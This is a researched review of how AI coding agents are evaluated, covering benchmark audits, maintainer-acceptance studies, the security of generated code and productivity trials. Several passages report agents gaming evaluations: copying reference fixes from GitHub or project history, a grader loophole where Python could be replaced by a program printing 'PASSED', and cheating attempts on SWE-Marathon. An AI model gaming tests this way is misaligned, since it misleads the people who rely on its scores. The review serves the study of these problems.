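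OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that scores on the public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models can't be the whole reason. Deng and colleagues list 43.6% for the best model of September 2025, so the 23.3% starting figure probably depends a good deal on the harness and its limits.

The July publication is mainly an audit of those 731 tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 that might be broken. Coding agents then investigated each of these in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the full set. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that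 put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

OpenAI again found strict tests and missing requirements, despite the lists that Pro's makers had added. It also found descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour and tests that covered too little of the requested feature. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It argues that pull requests are written for people who can talk to one another, and that their tests check one particular change.

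The 80.3% score suggests that models passed some of the tasks the audit found broken, since the highest possible score without them would be about 70%. Tests with low coverage explain only part of the difference, because OpenAI's two reviews found them in just 4.1% and 9.4% of the tasks. Models may also have inferred some unstated requirements from the surrounding code or memorized them.

Models also looked up answers during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those results held up once they blocked GitHub. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its rankings because some models had found the fixes in the projects' stored histories. Looking up fixes is easier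 to stop than contamination. Removing the history and closing the network prevents it, but neither step affects what the model has already memorized.

### Benchmarks and scores in late 2026

Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the benchmark, in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Because 228 of the repairs only concerned the grading setup and similar details, fewer than two thirds of the original tasks had been unfair. For another 119 tasks, the instructions had left out a requirement that the tests enforced, and the team added it. In one, a program had to list the applications on a Mac, and the test required the name "Sample" where the instruction implied "Sample.app".

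The team corrected the instructions rather than rewriting tests to suit them. After each correction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to write a working program from the new text alone. Grading now runs in a fresh copy of the project, because in the old setup an agent could replace Python with a program that printed "PASSED". During the test, agents can reach only the model over the internet.

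On the repaired tasks, the leading systems have almost no room left to improve. The hard subset contains 51 tasks, which the team chose partly because several models had failed them:

| Model | All 642 tasks (%) | 51 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 |
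| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six, a difference that chance could easily produce. The benchmark still separates cheaper models. The high scores support OpenAI's suspicion that flawed tasks caused many earlier failures. Of the 27 tasks whose repaired instructions the team examined closely, 18 had not been solved by any system before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those.

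A score of 99% shows that an agent can make a substantial change in a real repository when the instruction states everything the tests require. It is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a one-line request like the one for the refund function. It also doesn't rule out that the model remembered the fixes, because the repositories and their fixes are older than the models, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

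Developers still use the older benchmarks. In October 2026, *TestJack* (2026) described Verified as the de facto standard for coding agents. Epoch AI labels Verified "flawed" but continues to run 484 of its tasks, without network access or later project history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model, gave a score on the original Pro in August, after OpenAI had withdrawn its support for that benchmark. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should include a record of its audits, leak checks and hidden test requirements, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

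Flaws are common in other coding benchmarks too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists major problems in 77 of the 225 tasks in Aider Polyglot. Some maintainers now treat a benchmark as software that needs updates. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 led to a corrected version, 2.1.

Newer benchmarks are harder or use previously unpublished tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks that take an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. The leading agents of June 2026 solved fewer than 30% of them, and agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks that experts wrote from scratch, 76 of them private, and grades solutions by the task writers' own criteria instead of tests inherited from a pull request. In a minority of tasks, those criteria include points that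 a maintainer would raise in review, a standard that METR's maintainer study and the FrontierCode benchmark also apply.

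## Whether a maintainer would accept the code

A change is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it into the project, which requires more than passing the tests. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) cites earlier research in which maintainers judged pull requests by their quality, test coverage, and fit with the project's style and architecture.

### Why a maintainer may refuse a patch that passes

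Take the issue "Exporting a filtered table drops the last row" again. Suppose the fault is in `visible_rows`, a function that returns the rows matching the current filter but loses the last one whenever a filter is on. Exporting and printing both use this function. An agent submits the following patch, in which a plus sign marks a line to add and a minus sign a line to delete:

```
 def export_csv(table, path, separator=","):
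+    data2 = []
+    for i in range(len(table.rows)):
+        if table.matches(table.rows[i]) == True:
+            data2.append(table.rows[i])
     with open(path, "w", newline="") as f:
         writer = csv.writer(f, delimiter=separator)
         writer.writerow(table.columns)
-        writer.writerows(visible_rows(table))
+        writer.writerows(data2)
```

Exported files now have all their rows, and every test passes, including the hidden one for this issue. A maintainer would probably still refuse the patch. The agent worked around `visible_rows` instead of fixing it, so printing a filtered table drops the last row as before. The project also has two pieces of code that pick rows, and anyone who later changes how filters work has to know about both. Correcting `visible_rows` would have fixed both exporting and printing.

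The parts of mergeability in this table follow Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, a benchmark described below:

| Part | What it requires | The patch above |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The change solves the problem | Yes for exporting, but printing has the same bug |
| No damage elsewhere | Whatever worked before still works | Yes |
| Useful tests | New tests fail on the old code and pass on the new | It adds none |
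| Limited scope | The change touches only what it needs to | Yes |
| Readability | Other developers can follow the code | `data2` is a poor name, and `== True` is superfluous |
| Project conventions | The code follows the project's style and reuses what is there | It repeats the job of `visible_rows` |

### METR's study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would refuse patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks from their own projects. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, ranging in age from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025).

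The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who or what had written a patch, and it mixed in 47 of the original human patches. Every one of those had gone into the project years before, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the practical maximum and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

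$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted patch}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate was 50%. Patches that failed the automated tests counted as refused. In a small check of 27 issues, METR found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests.

The adjusted rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so we can't tell a strict project from a strict reviewer.

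Maintainers refused some patches for poor quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's standards. They refused others because the patch broke something else or did not solve the issue, even though it had passed the tests. The balance of these reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 produced many more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers refused most of the additional ones for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker in quality than Anthropic's models.

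The agents had one attempt at each task and couldn't revise their code after feedback. The human patches were finished work, and their authors could usually respond to reviewers before the merge. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the agents can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Reviewers also routinely request changes to human code.

Other features of the study helped the agents. METR deleted the agents' leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, so the patch in the example above would have had one fewer fault. The maintainers also did not have the automatic checks they usually rely on, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches.

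METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening. Automated scores rose about 10 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a very large margin of error. None of the five models is current. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* cites Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, as saying that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly.

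### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Reviewing every patch by hand is too slow for a benchmark that has to grade each new model, so the maintainers who work on FrontierCode write down their requirements in advance. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, created the benchmark and published the first version in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote that version's 150 tasks, which cover 36 open-source repositories, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's general guidelines on testing and style, and has to infer the other requirements from the code.

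Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. If a patch y misses any blocker, its score is zero. Otherwise the score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion i, and $c_i(y)$ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the blockers have a total weight of 6, reusing existing functions has 3, and clear names have 1. A patch that meets everything except reuse scores 70%. An average of 50% is therefore ambiguous. Every patch might have been acceptable but rough, or half of them might have been perfect and the rest unmergeable. Cognition separately reports the share of patches that meet all the blockers.

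Software checks many of the criteria. It runs hidden tests, the project's build and its style checks, and it can limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may add. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. For open-ended tasks, a language model may adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, which should prevent failures like the import error in pylint-4551. A language model also reads the patch and judges qualities such as readability.

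Lu and colleagues illustrate the standard with a task from a C++ project. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the others directly to `std::cerr`, the channel for error messages. The user sees the same text as with the maintainer's version. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. In an ordinary review, one comment would probably have got it fixed.

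### Scores from June to November 2026

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks of the first version of FrontierCode, with 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 was second with 6.3%. On all 150 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that permits legitimate use of the internet but gives a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contained the solution.

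Version 2.0 followed in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it covers 55% more repositories than version 1.1, its tasks have 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can work out from the instructions and the existing code. One such requirement is to fix a bug everywhere it occurs, even when the description mentions only one place. The export patch above would fail this requirement because printing still drops a row.

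Claude Opus 5.5 led version 2.0 in October with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2. The 13.4% from June is on a different scale, so comparing it with these scores doesn't show how much agents improved. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1.

Comparing models within version 2.0 is more informative. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, well under half of GPT-6 Astra's score, but the two scored almost the same on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which gives complete instructions. Models that are equally good at following complete instructions can evidently differ a great deal when they have to infer what a maintainer wants, although the FrontierCode tasks may also be harder in other ways.

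### Objections to FrontierCode

Maintainers disagree about what is acceptable, as the 68% in METR's study shows, and a FrontierCode rubric largely reflects one maintainer's judgment. According to Lu and colleagues, each task writer has to try to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and make sure the rubric accepts a valid solution that differs from the reference. The writer also produces four solutions of different quality to check that the rubric ranks them correctly, and other people review the task. These steps should catch careless rubrics, but they don't establish that a second maintainer of the same project would have chosen the same blockers.

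Much of the grading also relies on a language model. On Hacker News, swyx, a member of the FrontierCode team, said that a model judges about 60% of the criteria and that maintainers had validated every criterion. This addresses the concern that a model invented the standards, but a model can still misapply a good criterion or favour code in its own style.

Another participant asked why the charts had no error bars, given that the hardest set has only 50 tasks. Swyx replied that each task has 20 to 40 criteria and that reliable error bars would take 50 or more runs. The number of criteria reduces uncertainty less than it might seem to, because one missed blocker reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Readers also noticed that Opus 4.8 scored higher at low reasoning (8.2%) than at medium (5.9%). That may well be chance, and because Cognition reports every model at its best setting, lucky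 results raise the published scores. Swyx answered that his analysis found no meaningful effect on the ranking.

Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders cannot check the rubrics. The results on Epoch AI's page for version 1.1 come from Cognition's leaderboard, not from an independent replication. Cognition lets other companies have their models evaluated.

Cognition also has a commercial interest, since it sells an agent and trains its own models. The scores show no obvious favouritism. In Cognition's comparison of eight models, its SWE-2 came third on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. But the choice of what to measure may favour the company, because FrontierCode rewards agents that finish a job unattended, which is how Cognition wants Devin to work. It gives no credit for asking a good question or responding well to a reviewer. One participant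 in the discussion argued that a patch that can be fixed after one comment is worth much more than one from a model that is stuck. Swyx agreed that this would be interesting to test, but said it was harder to automate and that agents that need no help scale better.

### Acceptance in real projects

Maintainers accepted 73.5% of the agents' pull requests in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), a study of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Many of the accepted changes added new pylint warnings, often while removing old ones. Acceptance can therefore be a looser standard than careful review, and a merge is weak evidence that the code is good. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 bug fixes by five agents. The unmerged fixes often failed tests or were incomplete,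 but some remained unmerged because of workflow or timing issues that had little to do with the code.

At the other extreme, maintainers call some pull requests "AI slop", meaning generated contributions of little value. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests with such a label or title. It found 1,786 in 76 repositories, with about 42% of them in two projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Maintainers rarely merged these pull requests and typically closed them within three days. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed any that a maintainer closed without using one of these terms.

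The maintainers usually gave no reason. When they did, it could be as concrete as a failed build or as vague as "looks AI to me". METR's reviewers were less able to reject a patch for looking AI-written, because nobody told them where it came from. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-written change when they remained unsure about it. They also valued a clear statement of who takes responsibility for the code. A patch with good enough code may therefore be rejected because nobody can explain it and promise to maintain it.

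### How generated code holds up later

The duplicated logic in the export patch is a common fault. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents often ignore existing code and write new code that does the same job in a different way. If the original has a bug, a developer may fix it there and miss the copy. The reviewers in that study still reacted neutrally or positively, so duplicates can accumulate without objection.

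Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agents' code makes later work harder. They emptied some of the functions in a real repository and had an agent write them again. If the new versions passed all the existing tests, the agent then had to resolve an issue in that repository, once with its own functions and once with the human originals. Agents resolved fewer issues with their own code in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity mostly didn't explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better.

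Familiarity with the human functions, which are public, may account for some of this gap, as the experiment with disguised repositories suggests.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. Each agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. It succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often on its own work. In two thirds of those cases, the code it started from already failed hidden tests for an earlier change. In one sequence, an agent's code for the first change split input into lines incorrectly, and the agent reused the faulty logic in the second.

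The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier work passed all those tests and had not already solved the next task by accident. The agent then did 2.7 points better on its own code, a difference that could be chance. This suggests that old mistakes cause most of the trouble and awkward structure causes little. Patel and colleagues still found a disadvantage in code that had passed its tests, but existing tests can easily miss the kind of behaviour they link to failures. Both studies measured later work by agents only. A person who has to understand the code may have more trouble with duplication and poor names.

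Researchers have also tracked how soon somebody modifies agents' code after a merge. The idea that such code might be disposable comes partly from the company GitClear. *Will It Survive?* (2026) recounts that GitClear looked at about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that the share rewritten or reverted within two weeks rose as AI assistants spread. Later studies comparing agents' code with human code had conflicting results.

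Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, explain much of the conflict by analysing the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. The lines came from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. Code from agents that a developer supervised, mostly Copilot, tended to remain unmodified for longer than human code. For the autonomous agent Devin, the result depended on whether each line counted as independent evidence. When it did, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code. Only 3 did once Rahman and colleagues allowed for the fact that lines in one repository often change together. A single commit that renames a variable throughout a project can alter thousands of lines, so counting each line separately would exaggerate the evidence of bad code.

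Survival is an ambiguous measure of quality, because code may stay unmodified when it works well, when nobody uses it, or when nobody understands it well enough to change it. The analyses agree more closely on who maintains the code. People made most of the later changes to agents' code under every counting method that Rahman and colleagues tried.

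## Security flaws in generated code

A code change can do everything its description asks, pass the hidden tests and suit the maintainer, yet still let a stranger read the project's customer records. Descriptions usually say what should happen when people use the program as intended. Few state security requirements, which specify what must not happen whatever input an attacker sends, because requesters expect any competent programmer to know them, as they do the conventions for handling money.

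### A query that works and is unsafe

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks for a function that finds a customer's orders by surname. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and a program can put the surname into the command in two ways:

```
# Unsafe: the surname becomes part of the command
def find_orders(db, surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
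    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Safe: the surname travels separately
def find_orders(db, surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (surname,)).fetchall()
```

Both versions return the same orders for "Smith", so a unit test with that name passes either way. For "O'Brien", the unsafe version stops with an error because the apostrophe ends the quoted text after the O, and the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. Whoever types the surname can therefore change the command, and a hostile visitor could use this flaw, called SQL injection, to see other people's orders. In the safe version, the question mark holds a place for the surname, and the database treats whatever is entered there as data.

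The safe version takes no more code or effort to write than the unsafe one. Public code contains plenty of both, so a model trained on it can produce either.

### The first tests of Copilot

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, measured how often the preview version of GitHub Copilot wrote insecure code. They used 18 weaknesses from the list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE publishes every year. For each weakness, they wrote three unfinished programs that a careless programmer might complete unsafely, and collected up to 25 completions of each program from Copilot. They checked each completion only for that weakness, either by hand or with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which looks for faults in code without running it.

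Of the 1,084 valid programs, 44% had the weakness (50% in C and 38% in Python). Copilot's top-ranked completion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. Two further experiments, one on code that describes hardware, brought the total to 89 scenarios and 1,689 programs. About 40% of those programs were vulnerable.

Pearce and colleagues chose every scenario because it was prone to a particular security mistake, so their 40% figure doesn't apply to all of Copilot's code, though people often quote it as if it did. They counted flaws conservatively, ignoring any other weakness in a program and treating doubtful cases as safe. They didn't check whether the programs worked.

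One of the further experiments used 17 versions of a single prompt for a database function. These five are the most informative:

| Change to the prompt | Completions open to SQL injection |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| The comment asks for the job to be done "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| A comment mentions a fixed SQL injection flaw | 12 of 25 |
| A safe database function stands above | 0 of 18 |
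| An unsafe database function stands above | 17 of 18 |

The differences between the first three rows could be due to chance, and they show no sign that asking for security helped. Whether the generated code was secure depended almost entirely on the neighbouring code. The same tendency made Codex write worse programs after buggy examples.

Copilot improved somewhat in the next two years. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) replicated an earlier study with a later version of the tool. The share of insecure suggestions fell from 37% to about 27% in the replication, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

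### Compared with what people write

Whether 40% or 27% is a bad result depends on what a team is deciding. If it wants to release generated code without review, it should compare that code with code that has no known flaws. For a decision about whether to let developers use an assistant, the right comparison is with what they would write without one, in the same time and with the same access to the web. Pearce and colleagues had no programmers attempt their scenarios, so their study doesn't provide this second comparison.

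Code written by people is often insecure too. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues cite research that found vulnerabilities in 95% of Android apps because developers had misused cryptographic libraries. They also cite a study that found code copied from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in 15.4% of Android apps, and nearly all of that code had security flaws.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, made the comparison directly. They gave 47 people, most of them students, the same short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 of them an assistant built on Codex and left the other 14 without one. Everyone could search the web. These are the percentages of answers that the researchers rated secure, whether or not the answer worked:

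| Task | With the assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21 | 43 |
| Sign a message | 3 | 21 |
| Open files in one permitted folder only | 12 | 29 |
| Add a row to a database | 36 | 50 |
| Write a number with commas, in C | 21 | 14 |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. In the database task, one participant asked the assistant for the function and copied the query it returned, which joined the input onto the command as in the unsafe version above. But most people without the assistant also failed to write secure code on most of the tasks.

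Participants with the assistant were also more confident in the security of their code than participants without it, on average and on every task. Within that group, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, they gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from those who wrote secure answers. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

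The evidence that the assistant caused the flaws is weaker than the study's title suggests to many readers. The control group had 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and corrected for testing several tasks, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant on any single task. Over all tasks together, it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056). The best-known result is that 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote code open to SQL injection. However, a table in the same paper gives 21% for those without it, and a gap between 36% and 21% could easily be chance.

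Other user studies found less harm. In an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, described in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, people writing C with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs than a control group. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), a study with 25 participants, Copilot users wrote safer solutions to the harder problems, while Copilot made no difference on the easier one. C was also the one language in which Perry and colleagues saw no clear disadvantage, so the effect may depend on the task and on how much the programmer already knows.

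All three experiments used assistants from 2023 or earlier. They also examined small functions that a person assembled piece by piece, whereas a developer who supervises an agent may read a large change only once. Even if generated and human-written code had flaws at the same rate, a team that used an assistant to produce twice as much code would have twice as many flaws to find. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) cites comparisons in which generated code had its own types of vulnerabilities, which reviewers used to human mistakes might overlook.

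### Testing function and security together

A security score means little unless the code also works, since an empty function has no security flaws. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both. Each of its 392 tasks is to write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. The tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark tests whether each generated program does its job, then attacks it with prepared exploits.

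In *BaxBench*, the most accurate model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into around half of each model's working programs. The share of tasks for which a model wrote a program that both worked and withstood the attacks was 35% for the best model by that measure. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a static analyser's warning because it proves that the flaw is real. A program that withstands the attacks may still have flaws for which nobody prepared an exploit. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

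Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *RealSec-bench* from existing projects. They scanned popular Java repositories for security flaws, had experts confirm that the flaws were genuine, and chose 105 functions from 30 repositories. They then rewrote the docstrings to remove any hint of the flaw. A model has to write each function again from its docstring. It succeeds if the function passes the project's tests and the security check finds no flaws.

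All five models succeeded on fewer than 6% of the tasks at the first attempt. Most attempts failed because the code didn't work, not because it was insecure. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on only 16% of the tasks, probably in part because the basic prompt included no other code from the project. The security problem is clearer in the group of 18 tasks on cryptography and web security, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote seven functions that passed the functional tests, but none were secure.

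More than half of the benchmark's tasks involve log injection, in which a visitor's input can add false lines to the program's records. This is less serious than database theft, so the overall score is a poor measure of the worst flaws. The five models are from 2024 and 2025, and none of them worked as an agent. *SecRepoBench* (2025) tests agents in real repositories, using functional and security tests together, and describes its benchmark as the most challenging of that kind at the time.

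Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, complete ten risky web programs in four languages (*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, 2026). They found at least one weakness in most of the resulting programs. For GPT-5, the share with a weakness ranged from 40% in Go to 90% in JavaScript.

In that study, GPT-4.1's function for registering new users follows one well-known security rule but misses others. It passes the username to the database separately, as in the safe query above. It also hashes the password, as specified in the prompt's comment, so the database stores a scrambled form from which nobody can directly read the original. But it uses SHA-256, a fast method that would let a thief with a copy of the database test guesses quickly, so programmers use deliberately slow methods for passwords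 instead. When registration fails, the function also shows the visitor the database's error message, which may reveal how the system works.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also count the database password in the same function, "yourpassword", as a weakness. A developer would have to replace it before the program could run, so the risk depends on whether she puts the real password in the same place. The researchers say they counted weaknesses without establishing whether an attacker could exploit them, so their 90% is not comparable with the half of working programs that Vero and colleagues broke into.

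### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, but a general one achieves little. Dhuri cites an experiment by Blain and Noiseux in which telling seven models to write secure code lowered the share of vulnerable programs by only four percentage points. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) reports that changing the structure of the prompt redistributed weaknesses in Python code rather than reducing them.

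Adding security instructions to a prompt can also make the generated code less likely to work. When Wang and colleagues added five security principles to the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the functional tests on 9.5% of the tasks, down from 16.2%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, however, wrote more functions that were both correct and secure.

Specific rules seem to work better than a general instruction to write secure code, judging by how much Dhuri's written conventions reduced the scanner's findings. One of his rules requires every value to reach the database through a placeholder, which tells the model how to write a safe query. A model told only to be secure must first identify that an input such as a surname could be used to attack the database. Nobody has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same tasks, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks.

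### Fine-tuning on secure code

In the experiment by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced weaknesses by about 80% on average, more than any of three prompting methods. But the comparison favours fine-tuning, because each training set had 54 examples of secure code covering the same ten scenarios as the test. The result therefore doesn't show how the fine-tuned models would do on a new kind of program.

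Every method eliminated SQL injection, which has one standard fix, but none was as successful with input validation, where the right check depends on what the program is for. Some repairs also created new weaknesses, often in the code that the model had added to check the input.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) independently audited three older published techniques, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, using prompts designed to defeat them. Between 37% and 60% of the programs that counted as secure did not work. Static analysers, used alone, overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21.

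### Scanning and model review

Static analysers are fast and use few resources, and many teams already run them on every change. But someone has to separate the real warnings from the false ones. When Wang and colleagues had people check 89 CodeQL warnings, only 45% were genuine. Analysers also miss flaws. CodeQL failed to detect unsafe file paths and weak password hashing in Go code, so Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues had to write their own script for that language.

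Models can repair some of the weaknesses that a scanner finds. According to Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, Copilot's chat assistant fixed up to 55.5% of the weaknesses in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) when it received the scanner's warnings. They also describe a study by Yan and colleagues in which models had to both find and fix the weaknesses in generated code, which reduced vulnerabilities by at most 28%. The studies used different models and code, but the gap makes sense because a warning identifies the line to change and the reason for changing it.

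Models can also separate genuine warnings from false ones. In RealSec-bench, several models comment on each CodeQL warning, and another then decides whether it is genuine. This filtering raised the share of genuine warnings from 45% to 82% and kept 98% of the genuine ones. The models review only code that CodeQL has flagged, so code with a flaw that CodeQL misses still counts as secure.

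## Whether developers finish tasks faster

A model can write a function in seconds, but a developer still has to describe the task, read the result, correct it and check it for security flaws. These steps can take longer than the typing the model saves, so the model's speed is a poor guide to how soon the developer will finish.

### What a trial has to measure

The quantity to measure is how the time for a given task changes when a developer may use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, define it as

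$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[T_1]}{\mathbb{E}[T_0]} - 1,$$

where $T_1$ is the time a task takes if the developer may use AI, $T_0$ is the time it takes if she may not, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. If tasks take 60 minutes without AI and 45 minutes with it, S is −25%. A positive value means that developers are slower with AI. It is easy to confuse time with speed here, since a developer who needs 50% less time is working twice as fast, not one and a half times. Also, a task counts as "AI allowed" even if the developer decides not to use AI for it.

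A developer can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so a study has to compare different tasks or different people. That comparison is misleading if developers choose when to use AI. If a developer gives her half-hour jobs to an agent and does the two-hour jobs herself, her AI tasks will take a quarter as long as the others even if the agent makes no difference. A randomised trial avoids this by using something like a coin flip to decide who may use AI, or on which tasks, so the two groups differ in skill and task difficulty only by chance.

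Random assignment leaves several problems unsolved. In a small trial, one group may get harder tasks by chance. Participants know whether they have AI, which may change how hard they try, and some give up after learning their assignment. Random assignment also can't balance tasks that developers never submit to the trial, a problem that became serious in late 2025.

### The early trials of Copilot

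The best-known early result comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022, they hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. Everyone had to write the same simple web server in JavaScript, which would read a request as text and return the right response. The study timed participants until their submission passed 12 tests, which they could see. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%.

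These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. Four programmers, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, but the result held when the researchers left them out. Participants earned $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so they had more reason to hurry than to write maintainable code. Becker and colleagues add that a basic web server resembles a lot of public code, which the model had probably seen in training. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

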